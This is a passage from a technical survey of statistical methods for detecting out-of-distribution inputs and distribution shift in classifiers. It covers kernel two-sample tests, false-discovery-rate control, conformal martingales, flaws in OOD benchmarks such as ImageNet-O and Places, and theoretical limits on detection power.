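Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared two ways of testing whether a batch of images has shifted. Both start by turning each image into a list of numbers, such as a classifier's ten softmax probabilities. The first way runs a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each number separately and merges the p-values with Bonferroni's rule. The second runs a single test on the whole list, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

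MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y).

Here x and x′ are two reference images, y and y′ are two new images, and the kernel k measures how similar two images are. If the windows come from the same distribution, images resemble each other as much across windows as within them, and MMD² is close to zero.

The experiments applied ten kinds of shift, including added noise, rotation and the removal of one class, to handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. The shifts affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images. The table gives the share of shifts detected at a 5% level for each number of new images.

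| Numbers per image | Test | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probabilities | Separate tests, Bonferroni | 19% | 47% | 70% |
| Softmax probabilities | MMD | 16% | 35% | 50% |
| 32 features from an untrained network | Separate tests, Bonferroni | 12% | 33% | 56% |
| 32 features from an untrained network | MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% |
| Raw pixels | Separate tests, Bonferroni | 3% | 36% | 54% |
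| Raw pixels | MMD | 14% | 28% | 55% |

Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that the separate tests did about as well as MMD despite Bonferroni's heavy correction. Which approach did better depended on the input. The separate tests did best with the softmax probabilities, where Bonferroni divides the significance level by only ten. For a digit image with 784 pixels, it divides the level by 784, so each pixel's test needs a p-value below about 0.00006.

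Dadalto and colleagues avoided Bonferroni's correction in their window tests by merging each image's 14 scores before running a single Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

Batch tests are weak when few inputs have shifted. With 100 images, the separate tests on softmax probabilities detected 64% of the shifts that affected every image but only 25% of those that affected one image in ten. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection may work better when few images have shifted, and note that their method cannot decide whether a particular image is OOD.

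A batch test can also detect a real shift that does not matter. The method found a difference between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, which are supposed to be a random split. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right, and a direct comparison of the two sets of sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The shift did not harm the classifier. Larger batches make smaller differences statistically significant, so an alarm about a large batch is not evidence that the model's accuracy has fallen.

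### Merging kernels and calibrating by permutation

The kernel in Rabanser and colleagues' MMD test has a bandwidth, which sets how close two images must be to count as similar. A small bandwidth reveals local differences between the distributions, and a large one broad differences. A common choice is the median distance between the pooled inputs, but Schrab, Kim and colleagues point out in *MMD Aggregated Two-Sample Test* (2021) that this choice gives the test little power when the distributions differ at another scale. Choosing the bandwidth on held-out data leaves less data for the test.

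Their own test, MMDAgg, uses many bandwidths and calibrates them together by permutation. A permutation test pools the two windows, reassigns the inputs to windows at random, and recomputes the statistic. If the null hypothesis is true, the real assignment is no different from the random ones, so its statistic is equally likely to take any rank among them. MMDAgg works in three steps:

1. One set of permutations gives each bandwidth its own threshold at some level u.
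2. A second set estimates how often at least one statistic exceeds its threshold.
3. A bisection search finds the largest u for which this happens at most 5% of the time.

MMDAgg is the batch version of ranking a merged statistic on held-out data. It accounts for the correlation between bandwidths, which Bonferroni's rule ignores. With Bonferroni's rule, 12,000 tests at an overall level of 5% would need at least 239,999 permutations before any of them could reject the null hypothesis. Schrab and colleagues used up to 12,000 kernels with MMDAgg and saw no loss of power from adding more, probably because neighbouring bandwidths give nearly the same statistic. They also found that MMDAgg had almost as much power on images as tests that use neural networks.

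Biggs, Schrab and Gretton (2023), in *MMD-FUSE*, avoid the second set of permutations by merging the kernels into one statistic first. As *Classical and quantum kernel fusion for two-sample testing* (2025) writes it for r equally weighted kernels, the statistic is

(1/λ) · ln[(exp(λ·MMD²₁) + … + exp(λ·MMD²ᵣ))/r].

This is a soft maximum, which moves from the average of the values towards the largest as λ grows. For the values 0.5, 1 and 4, whose average is 1.83, it is 3.45 when λ = 2. Biggs and colleagues also propose a version that normalises each kernel's value first, because the scale of MMD varies with the bandwidth. They report that MMD-FUSE compares favourably with the aggregated tests in both power and amount of computation. Researchers still use both methods as baselines, for example in *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026).

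The permutation guarantee holds for any statistic, including those computed from ordinary OOD scores. A developer can compute a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic for each of K scores, merge the K statistics in any fixed way, and compare the result with the values it takes when inputs are randomly reassigned between the two windows. The inputs must be exchangeable across the windows. Exchangeability fails if the reference window contains the detector's training data, or if each window is a stretch of video in which neighbouring frames look alike.

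Biggs and colleagues show that a test may use features learned from the two windows it compares, provided the training does not use labels for which window each input came from. For example, the features can come from an autoencoder trained on the pooled inputs. A classifier trained to tell the windows apart uses those labels, so it needs separate data or retraining for every permutation.

Fisher's rule can also combine the conformal p-values of all the inputs in the batch, but it needs the correction described earlier because the p-values share a calibration set. Bates and colleagues calculate that when the batch is three times as large as the calibration set, the uncorrected test at a nominal 5% level has a false-alarm rate of at least 71.7% for the worst 10% of calibration sets.

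### Flagging inputs without too many false alarms

Most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate per input is low. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images come from the new camera in the earlier example. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate flags 64 of them on average, along with 45 of the 900 in-distribution images, so about 41% of its alarms are false. If only ten of the 1,000 images come from the new camera, nearly 90% of the alarms are false.

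The false discovery proportion is the share of flagged inputs that are in-distribution, and the false discovery rate is its expected value. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls this rate by adapting the threshold to the batch. At a threshold t, a batch of m inputs produces at most mt false alarms on average. If the procedure flags k inputs at the threshold αk/m, this bound equals αk, which is a share α of the flagged inputs.

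For a batch of 900 in-distribution images and 100 from a new camera, with exact p-values and α = 10%, the procedure sets a threshold of about 0.002. It flags about 20 of the new-camera images and two of the in-distribution ones. It misses most of the new-camera images because many of them still look ordinary after a shift of two standard deviations, and many of the 900 in-distribution images look equally odd.

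### Why a shared calibration set does no harm here

The p-values in a batch depend on each other through the calibration set, yet the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure remains valid. Bates and colleagues proved this by showing that the p-values meet the positive-dependence condition described earlier. Gao and Roquain (2026), in *On min-Storey estimators for multiple testing and conformal novelty detection*, work with a more direct argument:

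1. Take one in-distribution input and pool its score with the n calibration scores. Each of the n + 1 pooled scores is equally likely to be the test input's.
2. If the procedure flags this input, the total number of flags, k, does not depend on which pooled score is the test input's. Exchanging it with a calibration score can change the other p-values only for inputs with more extreme scores, and the procedure flags those anyway.
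3. Given the pool and the other test scores, the input's p-value is therefore at or below αk/m with probability at most αk/m.
4. A false flag adds 1/k to the false discovery proportion, so the input's expected contribution is at most (αk/m) × (1/k) = α/m.

Summing over the m₀ in-distribution inputs gives a false discovery rate of at most αm₀/m. The argument requires the calibration scores and the in-distribution test scores to be exchangeable, given the OOD scores.

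This result does not cover several scores of one input. Exchanging that input with a calibration image changes all of its p-values, so the number of small p-values no longer stays fixed. Running Benjamini–Hochberg on all K × m p-values has the same problem, and it counts false detections by score-input pair instead of by input.

Ranking a merged statistic, as described earlier, solves this problem by giving each input one conformal p-value. The proof then applies across inputs no matter how the scores are correlated.

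Another option is the e-BH procedure, which takes a batch of m inputs and flags the k with the largest e-values, where k is the largest number for which all k e-values are at least m/(αk). Lee and colleagues explain that it controls the false discovery rate at level α under any dependence between the e-values. A developer can therefore average the e-values of several scores for each input and then apply e-BH across the batch. The threshold is high, since flagging 20 of 1,000 inputs at α = 10% requires an e-value of at least 500 for each of the 20.

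### Using the number of OOD inputs and when they arrive

Since the bound is αm₀/m, the procedure is too strict when many inputs are OOD. If half of them are, a target of 10% gives an actual rate of at most 5%. Storey's correction estimates the in-distribution share as

(1 + number of p-values above λ) / (m(1 − λ)),

and divides α by the result. The idea is that large p-values come mostly from in-distribution inputs. If 420 of 1,000 p-values exceed λ = 0.5, the estimate is 0.84 and the procedure runs at 11.9% instead of 10%. Bates and colleagues proved that this preserves the guarantee for conformal p-values, although it can fail for other positively dependent p-values.

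OOD inputs with unusually large p-values distort the estimate. Gao and Roquain's method searches for a range of p-values that contains few OOD inputs and estimates the share from that range alone. In a simulation with 1,000 test inputs, half of them OOD, it flagged 112.6 inputs on average, compared with 99.7 for the ordinary procedure and at most 106.8 for the Storey corrections they tried. They prove that it still controls the false discovery rate. When OOD inputs are rare, as in most monitoring, these corrections all change little.

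The time or place of an input can help more, because OOD inputs often arrive in clusters. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing*, divide each p-value by a weight that is larger where outliers seem common. Weighted p-values are no longer valid, so the method pairs every test input with a held-out in-distribution "mirror" input that gets the same weight. An in-distribution test input and its mirror are equally likely to look stranger than the other, so the number of mirrors that look stranger than their partners estimates the number of false alarms. If 40 test inputs and three mirrors pass a threshold and look stranger than their partners, the estimated false share is (1 + 3)/40, or 10%. The method needs one spare in-distribution input for each test input.

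### Bounds that hold at every threshold

The false discovery rate is an average, so the proportion of false flags in one batch can be much higher. The guarantee also no longer holds if someone runs the procedure at 5%, sees too few flags and tries 10%. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) addresses both problems by giving a bound on that proportion that holds for every threshold at once, with a probability such as 90%.

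The joint distribution of in-distribution conformal p-values depends only on the sizes of the calibration set and the batch, so the method can simulate it with uniform random numbers. For each simulated batch, it takes the share of p-values below each threshold t, subtracts t, divides by √(t(1 − t)), and records the largest result. The 90th percentile of these results determines a curve, and in 90% of in-distribution batches the share stays below that curve at every threshold. Suppose the curve equals 0.022 at t = 0.01 and a detector flags 80 of 1,000 inputs at that threshold. Then, with 90% confidence, at most 22 of the flags are false, so the false discovery proportion is at most 27.5%.

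The method tightens the bound in two ways. First, if at most five of 60 flags are false at a strict threshold, and a looser one adds five flags, then at most ten are false at the looser one, even if the curve allows 15. Second, the method uses the number of large p-values to limit how many inputs can be in-distribution.

In simulations with 1,000 calibration inputs and 1,000 test inputs, 10% of them OOD, the bound held at every threshold in 96 of 100 runs. Song and colleagues acknowledge that it can be loose at any one threshold. The bound applies to one p-value per input, so a detector with several scores has to merge them first.

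### Repeated tests on a stream

A monitor that tests a stream repeatedly will eventually raise a false alarm. If it runs 100 independent tests at 5%, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Even at 0.1% per test, the probability is 9.5%. That risk may be acceptable if each alarm only sends one image to a doctor, but not if an alarm means that the scanner has changed and the hospital should stop using the model.

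Bonferroni's rule requires the number of tests to be known in advance. An hourly test over one year would need a threshold of 0.05/8,760, and conformal p-values can only be that small with at least 175,199 calibration inputs. The rule also doesn't account for evidence that builds up over many inputs when none of them is extreme.

*CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) applies Fisher's rule to time series. The detector alters a window of consecutive inputs, for example by reversing it, and scores how badly a network recognises the alteration. It repeats this with several random alterations and merges the resulting conformal p-values with Fisher's rule, treating them as independent. The p-values are dependent, however, because they all come from the same window, even though the alterations are drawn independently. An unusual but in-distribution window can therefore give several small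 p-values at once, which raises the false-alarm rate above its nominal level. Ranking the merged statistic against its values on held-out windows would correct this for a single window, but not for a long series of overlapping windows.

### Conformal martingales

A conformal martingale accumulates evidence over time without a fixed number of tests. It compares each new input with all the earlier ones. The p-value of input t is

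pₜ = (A + θE)/t,

where A is the number of the first t inputs with higher scores, E is the number with equal scores (including the new input itself), and θ is a random number between 0 and 1. If the stream is exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniform, because the rank of the newest input reveals nothing about the order of the earlier ones.

The method then bets against uniformity. It starts with one unit of capital and multiplies it by f(pₜ) at each step, where f is a calibrator that turns a p-value into an e-value. With f(p) = 1/(2√p), p-values of 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64 multiply the capital by 5, 1 and 0.625. The expected capital never exceeds one if the stream is exchangeable.

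A detector that raises an alarm when the capital reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the stream runs. If the bettor stops as soon as the capital reaches 20, the expected final capital is still at most one, so by Markov's inequality the probability of reaching 20 is at most 1/20. This result is called Ville's inequality.

The monitor detects a change more slowly after a long run of in-distribution inputs. With this f, the capital typically shrinks by about 18% per in-distribution input, to roughly 0.000000004 after 100 inputs. If every p-value after the change is 0.01, the monitor then needs 14 inputs to raise an alarm, compared with two at the start of the stream.

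*Offline changepoint localization using a matrix of conformal p-values* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2026) describes conformal versions of two older procedures for detecting changes, CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts. Shiryaev–Roberts adds 1 to the running total at every step before multiplying, which gives Rₜ = (Rₜ₋₁ + 1) · f(pₜ). On in-distribution data Rₜ grows by one per input on average, so if the alarm threshold is 10,000, a false alarm takes at least 10,000 inputs on average. The procedure reacts faster, but it is now certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

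Shifted inputs also join the comparison set, so the monitor has to detect a change before new shifted inputs begin to look normal. For example, after 1,000 normal inputs and 1,000 clearly shifted ones, a new shifted input can have a p-value anywhere between 0 and 0.5. The monitor also tests only whether the stream is exchangeable, so it misses a shift that was present from the first input unless the developer starts the stream with held-out in-distribution inputs.

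### Combining detectors over time

When several detectors monitor one stream, a natural rule is to average their e-values at each step, which allows for any dependence between detectors, and multiply the averages over time. Suppose that at each step one of four detectors has an e-value of 10 and the others have 0.5. The average is 2.875, and the capital reaches 23.8 after three steps. The high e-value can come from a different detector each time. If each of the four has it once in four steps, the product of the averages is 68, although each detector's own product is only 1.25.

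Multiplying e-values over time requires each one to have an expected value of at most one, given everything before it. Two common designs break this condition.

One approach uses a fixed calibration set for the whole stream. Each p-value is valid on its own, but an unlucky calibration set makes all of them too small together. For example, with smoothed p-values from 1,000 calibration inputs and the e-value 2(1 − p), the expected product after 100 in-distribution inputs is about 5 instead of 1, so Ville's inequality no longer applies. Calibration-conditional p-values fix this but reduce power somewhat. If the inputs are independent, these p-values remain valid given the past, for every detector at once, for all but a share δ of calibration sets.

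The second design runs a separate conformal ranking for each score. Each score's p-values are independent of that score's past, but not always of the other scores' past. Suppose the first score is symmetric around zero and the second is its absolute value. If the second input is higher than the first input on the first score but lower on the second score, the first input's first score must have been negative. The third input then has a 1/2 chance of having the highest first score so far, instead of 1/3, so the expected value of the next average can exceed one.

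One way to avoid this problem is to merge each input's scores with a fixed rule and run one conformal martingale on the merged values. Another valid choice is to run a separate martingale for each of the K detectors and raise an alarm when any of them reaches K/α, which is 80 for four detectors at 5%. This applies Bonferroni's rule to whole streams. It suits a shift that one detector responds to consistently, but not one that different detectors respond to at different times.

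An alarm does not show when the change happened. For a recorded sequence with at most one change, Dandapanthula and Ramdas test every possible changepoint. For each one, they rank the inputs on either side, check whether each side's p-values look uniform, and merge the two results into one p-value. The changepoints with p-values above 5% form a 95% confidence set, provided the inputs before the change are independent of those after it and each group is exchangeable. This guarantee is for a sequence of fixed length and may not hold for a recording that ends because a monitor raised an alarm, since the data then determine its length.

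## How combined detectors are evaluated and where their guarantees end

The guarantees for combined detectors limit false alarms on inputs that resemble the calibration data. They do not cover power, the probability of detecting an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, which researchers estimate on benchmark datasets. The usual measures leave out much of what matters in practice. Several popular benchmarks also label images as OOD when they show in-distribution objects.

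### Rare OOD inputs and AUROC

Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD, and a detector has 95% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. It flags 95 of the 100 OOD inputs and 495 of the 9,900 in-distribution ones, so only 95 of its 590 alarms, or 16%, are correct. Catching all 100 OOD inputs would raise this share only to 17%. For 90% of the alarms to be correct at the same power, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

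AUROC is a poor guide to performance at such low rates because it averages over all thresholds. Hennhöfer and Preisach compare two scores that both have an AUROC of 0.9. One gives OOD inputs many moderately small p-values, with density proportional to (1 − p)⁸, while the other gives them many tiny p-values, with density proportional to p^(−8/9). The table shows the resulting detection rates.

| False-alarm rate | Many moderately small p-values | Many tiny p-values |
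|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.8% | 93% |
| 5% | 37% | 72% |
| 1% | 9% | 60% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 46% |

Hennhöfer and Preisach then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at a 10% level to batches of 1,000 inputs, 5% of them OOD, with 1,000 calibration inputs. The procedure detected 0.02% of the OOD inputs with the first score in the table and 49.5% with the second. It detected 9.6% with another score with many tiny p-values, although that score's AUROC was only 0.8. The first score had a higher AUROC, so choosing between these two by AUROC would have favored the one that detected fewer OOD inputs.

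### Thresholds set on the test data

Many papers also report the detection rate at a 5% false-alarm rate. They usually compute it at the threshold that 5% of the in-distribution test images exceed, so the measured false-alarm rate is 5% by construction. This fairly compares how well combination rules rank inputs, but it cannot reveal an error in the detector's own threshold.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents trained by reinforcement learning, uses the anomalous test data to set the highest threshold that still catches 95% of the anomalies, then counts false alarms on normal data. A developer could not set this threshold without samples of the anomalies the detector will face. The benchmark also measures how long a detector takes to raise an alarm. On the harder anomalies, different detectors did best on AUROC, false alarms and delay, so a detector that ranked inputs well could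 still raise the alarm late.

### Averages and worst cases

The main reason to combine tests is to protect against an unknown shift, so the worst result and the spread across OOD datasets matter more than the average. The CLIP-based detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) missed 18% of texture images and 61% of NINCO images at a 5% false-alarm rate. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, it missed 60% of CIFAR-10 images and 0.01% of handwritten digits. The last two miss rates average 30%, which is far from both. Adding another dataset as easy as the digits would lower the average even if the detector stayed the same.

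A detector's lowest AUROC is easier to interpret alongside a measure of the harm the fault causes. In *VMEM-φ*, Rana, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) simulated six sensor faults in an event camera, which records changes in brightness at each pixel. Their detector takes the largest of three scores. On single frames at the highest severity, it had an AUROC of 0.545 for a fault that swaps brightening and darkening, and 0.551 for a flood of spurious events. The swap lowered the object-recognition network's accuracy by only about 4%, so missing it does little harm, but the flood reduced the network's accuracy score from 0.341 to 0.003. Pooling 64 frames, about three seconds of recording, raised the AUROC for the flood to 0.892.

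### A sound protocol

A fair evaluation needs separate data for fitting the scores, choosing the combination rule, calibrating the threshold and measuring the result. Rana and colleagues used 50% of their recordings for fitting, 10% for calibration, 10% for studying the detector's settings and 30% for the final test. They kept all frames from a recording in the same part because neighbouring frames look alike. They did not use results on the simulated faults to select the final detector.

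Choosing a rule or a subset of scores on the OOD test sets makes the result look too good. Suppose 20 rules are equally good, and each measured AUROC has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The top-scoring rule will then appear about 0.9 points better than it is, on average, which is more than the gap between the better rules in many experiments.

Some benchmarks, including OpenOOD, provide separate OOD images for making such choices. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) follows OpenOOD. This keeps the test images out of tuning, but Hossain, Bhuian and colleagues (2026), in *MM++*, argue that weights fitted to stand-in OOD data bias a detector towards those particular anomalies. A stricter test is to choose the rule using all but one kind of shift and measure its performance on the kind left out.

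A combined detector should also be compared with the best single detector and with a plain average of the normalised scores, all at the same false-alarm rate. The plain average matters because it produced most of the gain when Dadalto and colleagues merged 14 detectors. For a fair comparison, the single detector should be one that a developer could have chosen in advance.

To check the false-alarm rate, researchers can repeatedly split held-out in-distribution data into calibration and test parts and compare the measured rate with the nominal one. With 1,000 images in each part, the measured rate of a correct 5% detector has a standard deviation of about one percentage point, so a single result of 6% is not evidence of a fault. Power, the share of OOD inputs detected, can vary much more. In one simulation by Hennhöfer and Preisach, the score had an AUROC of 0.99 and 2% of inputs were OOD.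 Average power was 43%, but it was below 10% for about a tenth of calibration sets and above 70% for another tenth.

Random division makes the calibration and test images exchangeable, so a detector that ranks its merged statistic correctly will meet its nominal false-alarm rate on average in this test, even if it later misses that rate in use. The test can expose programming errors and false assumptions of independence, but checking whether the guarantee holds in practice requires in-distribution test images from a later date or a different site.

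### ImageNet objects in OOD test sets

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the OOD datasets commonly used with ImageNet. They counted an image as OOD only if it contained no object from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, even in the background. By this definition, many of the images were in-distribution.

| OOD dataset | Share with ImageNet objects |
|---|---|
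| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-Easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-Hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of the supposedly new classes overlap with ImageNet classes. For example, the Places dataset has a class for hayfields, and ImageNet has a class for hay. In other images, an object from an ImageNet class appears by accident, such as a zebra among the photographs of striped textures.

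Out-of-distribution test images that contain ImageNet objects can penalise the better model. One such photograph shows a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet class, with oranges in the background. A strong network recognised the oranges and accepted the image, which counted as an error. A weaker network mistook the animal for a squirrel monkey but had low confidence, so its rejection counted as a success. On the Species dataset, more than 85% of the images that a strong detector "wrongly" accepted contained ImageNet objects. Removing such images improved the results of the Mahalanobis distance more than those of the maximum softmax probability.

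A detector that perfectly separated the truly OOD images in Places but treated the others as ordinary ImageNet images would have an AUROC of only 0.70. Dadalto and colleagues' merged detector scored 0.93 there, so it must rank many images with ImageNet objects as abnormal. Whether this is a mistake depends on the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is that an image comes from the same distribution as ImageNet, a detector is right to reject a hayfield photo from another collection, even though hay is an ImageNet class.

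The merged detector's advantage is also smaller on cleaner data. On the three cleanest datasets (OpenImage-O, iNaturalist and NINCO), it led the best single detector by an average of 0.7 points of AUROC, about half its average lead across all eight datasets.

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO, a replacement with 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked every image by eye. *ICONIC-444* (2026) points out that NINCO is small and that models pretrained on large collections may already have seen similar images, which would inflate their results.

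In-distribution test sets contain errors too. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) identifies 655 OOD images among the 50,000 in ImageNet's validation set. That is 1.3% of the set, so at a measured false-alarm rate of 5%, up to a quarter of the "false" alarms could be correct. These images are also hard to detect. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a strong classifier with the best of 21 detectors for each dataset missed about 65% of them, compared with 17% of the images in NINCO. The best detector was chosen after the results were known, so a developer who must choose beforehand would probably do worse.

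Other faults in the test datasets are harder to notice. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) found the same photograph of an igloo in Places and in ImageNet's validation set. The paper also measured how closely images from four OOD collections resembled their nearest ImageNet image in CLIP's features. A similarity threshold that accepted 95% of other ImageNet images accepted 94% to 99% of the OOD images. This shows that these supposedly distant datasets are not visually distant from ImageNet, though it does not prove that they contain ImageNet objects.

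*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark in which images from a class labeled OOD remained in the data used to fit the detector. The detector therefore learned to treat that class as normal, which can push AUROC below 0.5.

### Benchmark practice in 2025 and 2026

*Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls AUROC and FPR95 the two most widely used measures. Both describe how well a detector's scores rank inputs. *ICONIC-444* reports that ImageNet is now the default in-distribution dataset for large images. Cleaner test sets have not replaced the old ones. OpenOOD pairs NINCO with SSB-Hard, and *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, an introduction from November 2026, still lists ImageNet-O among the common choices.

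*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 networks that share one architecture but were trained on ImageNet in different ways. It also reports AUROC separately for in-distribution images that the network classified correctly and for those it misclassified, which helps distinguish OOD detection from error prediction.

*Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) combines OpenOOD with benchmarks of medical and industrial images. It tunes the settings of existing detectors separately for each benchmark, because most of them were developed on everyday photographs. Tuning makes the comparison fairer to those detectors, but an untuned detector may do worse on a new kind of image.

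### A harmless change after calibration

Suppose a hospital replaces its camera after calibrating a detector. The classifier works as well as before, but the new images are slightly sharper. They are therefore no longer exchangeable with the calibration images, and the false-alarm guarantee does not apply to them.

Combining tests can make the problem worse. Suppose the change raises each of four independent, normally distributed scores by half a standard deviation. At a nominal 5% level, a single score then flags 13% of the harmless new images. Taking the smallest of the four p-values flags 16%. Stouffer's rule flags 26%, because it adds up weak evidence of a shift whether or not the shift matters.

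If the old images cover the same range as the new ones but in different proportions, weighting can restore validity. Hennhöfer and Preisach describe a weighted conformal p-value, in which w(x) is how many times more likely input x is under the new conditions than under the old:

p = (w(x) + total weight of calibration inputs with scores at least as high) / (w(x) + total weight of all calibration inputs).

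Weighting reduces the amount of usable calibration data. If 100 of 1,000 calibration images have a weight of 9.1 and the other 900 have a weight of 0.1, the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², gives 121. A new image with a weight of 9.1 cannot have a p-value below 0.009, nine times the minimum without weighting. In practice the weights are estimates, which adds more error.

If a hospital's new camera produces images unlike any in the calibration set, no weighting helps. The hospital then needs fresh in-distribution images to recalibrate the detector, but it can keep the same scores.

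### Rare subgroups

An overall false-alarm rate of 5% can hide large differences between groups. If the rate is 4% for 95% of patients and 24% for the other 5%, the overall rate is 5%. This can happen when a small group has unusual but healthy scans.

The direct remedy is to rank each input only against calibration inputs from its own group. This gives every group its own guarantee, but the groups must be known and large enough. If a group makes up 5% of 1,000 calibration images, it has only 50, which is too few for a test at the 1% level to ever raise an alarm.

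Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization*, replace fixed groups with similarity. Their October 2026 method tests whether a measurement is unusual for its context, such as the number of bicycles rented at a given hour. It works in three steps:

1. It computes a score for every calibration input and for the new input.
2. For each of them, it estimates how extreme the score is among inputs with a similar context, giving closer contexts more weight.
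3. It ranks the new input's local result among those of the calibration inputs.

The ranking is valid because the second step treats the new input and the calibration inputs alike. The method also uses the other test inputs to make the local estimates more stable, weighting them to account for the possibility that some are OOD.

With one type of score and a target false discovery rate of 20%, the method found 57% of the unusual bicycle counts, compared with 26% for ordinary conformal p-values. On house prices it found 79%, compared with 57%. Both tests suit the method. Wu and colleagues defined unusual houses as those with extreme scores within expensive or cheap neighbourhoods, and the method used the same division to compare houses. They created the unusual bicycle counts by adding an amount that depended on the hour.

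The method should make false-alarm rates more even across contexts, but it does not guarantee a rate for each one. Wu and colleagues prove that the p-values are valid on average over all contexts. Their proof for the false discovery rate also assumes that the mix of contexts stays the same after calibration. They report that the method tolerates some changes in the mix, but the guarantee does not cover those changes.

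### Inputs designed to evade detection

An attacker who disguises an OOD input reduces the detector's power but does not invalidate the false-alarm guarantee. If the attacker knows the network and the scores, they can adjust the input until the merged statistic looks ordinary. A convincing evaluation therefore has to include attacks on the whole combined detector, as Raghuram and colleagues did with JTLA.

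The combination rule affects how easily an attacker can evade the detector. Suppose one of four scores is four standard deviations above normal and the attacker cannot lower it. Under Stouffer's rule at a 5% level, the attacker can avoid an alarm by bringing each of the other three scores about a quarter of a standard deviation below its average. Fisher's rule and the smallest p-value rule would still raise an alarm, whatever the other three scores were.

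An attacker who can submit many ordinary inputs could also use them to hide an unusual one. In simulations by Hennhöfer and Preisach, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure detected a single OOD input 75% of the time in a batch of 25 but only 45% of the time in a batch of 250, although the input's p-value was the same.

Tampering with the calibration data is more damaging. If 50 of 1,000 calibration inputs score at least as high as the attacker's input, the p-value of the attacker's input is at least 51/1001, just above 0.05, so a 5% test never flags it. Unnoticed OOD inputs in the calibration set can accidentally have the same effect.

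### Theoretical limits on power

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, proved that no score computed from a single input can detect every shift. For essentially any score, even one based on perfect knowledge of the in-distribution data, some other distribution produces the same distribution of scores, so at every threshold the detector flags inputs from that distribution only as often as it flags in-distribution inputs.

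For example, a test based on likelihoods under the reference distribution P can do no better than guessing. Suppose P gives each of ten images a probability of 1%. Another distribution gives one of them a probability of 10%, never produces the other nine, and otherwise matches P. The likelihoods under P then have the same distribution whether the images come from P or from the other distribution.

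A merged statistic is also a single score, so the result applies to every combined detector. Using more scores makes some of the undetectable shifts detectable, but the same construction still produces undetectable shifts whenever different images can have the same value on every score. This limit holds even with the best rule for combining the chosen scores, so it is separate from Birnbaum's result that no combination rule is best against all alternatives.

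Zhang and colleagues also show that no test can avoid errors if OOD inputs can fall where in-distribution inputs occur. They doubt that this explains the failures of likelihood on standard benchmarks, because nobody would expect to draw an image of a house number from CIFAR-10's distribution of animals and vehicles. They attribute the failures to inaccurate models instead. On this view, a typicality test, like the one Bergamin and colleagues combined with Rao's test, may help by compensating for the model's errors.

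Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* whether more in-distribution training data can solve the problem. They call detection learnable if, as the training data grow, some algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest its class of classifiers allows, at a rate that holds for every pair of in-distribution and out-of-distribution data distributions under consideration. If all pairs are possible, detection is not learnable for any non-trivial class of classifiers. The training data contain no out-of-distribution examples, so they don't depend on which shift comes later.

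Fang and colleagues proved that OOD detection can be unlearnable even when the in-distribution and OOD distributions do not overlap. A gap in the training data might contain in-distribution inputs not yet seen, or OOD inputs might appear there. They also found conditions under which detection is learnable, for example when the number of possible in-distribution datasets is finite and the classifiers meet a compatibility condition. They conclude that different situations need different algorithms. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the impossibility results to AUROC, so the limits apply to ranking inputs as well as to choosing a threshold.

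Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, reach a more hopeful result by relaxing the definition of learnability to let the amount of data needed depend on the distribution, with no limit known in advance. Detection is then learnable if OOD inputs always lie more than some known distance τ from in-distribution ones. In this case, their general procedure becomes a nearest-neighbour rule that accepts an input if it lies within τ of a training example and flags it otherwise. The rule never accepts an OOD input, and its false alarms disappear as the training data fill the in-distribution region. For images, filling that region could take an enormous number of examples.

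Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors work in practice partly because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties such as this separation. They give ImageNet and ImageNet-O as an example, but Bitterwolf and colleagues found ImageNet objects in a fifth of the ImageNet-O images they inspected.
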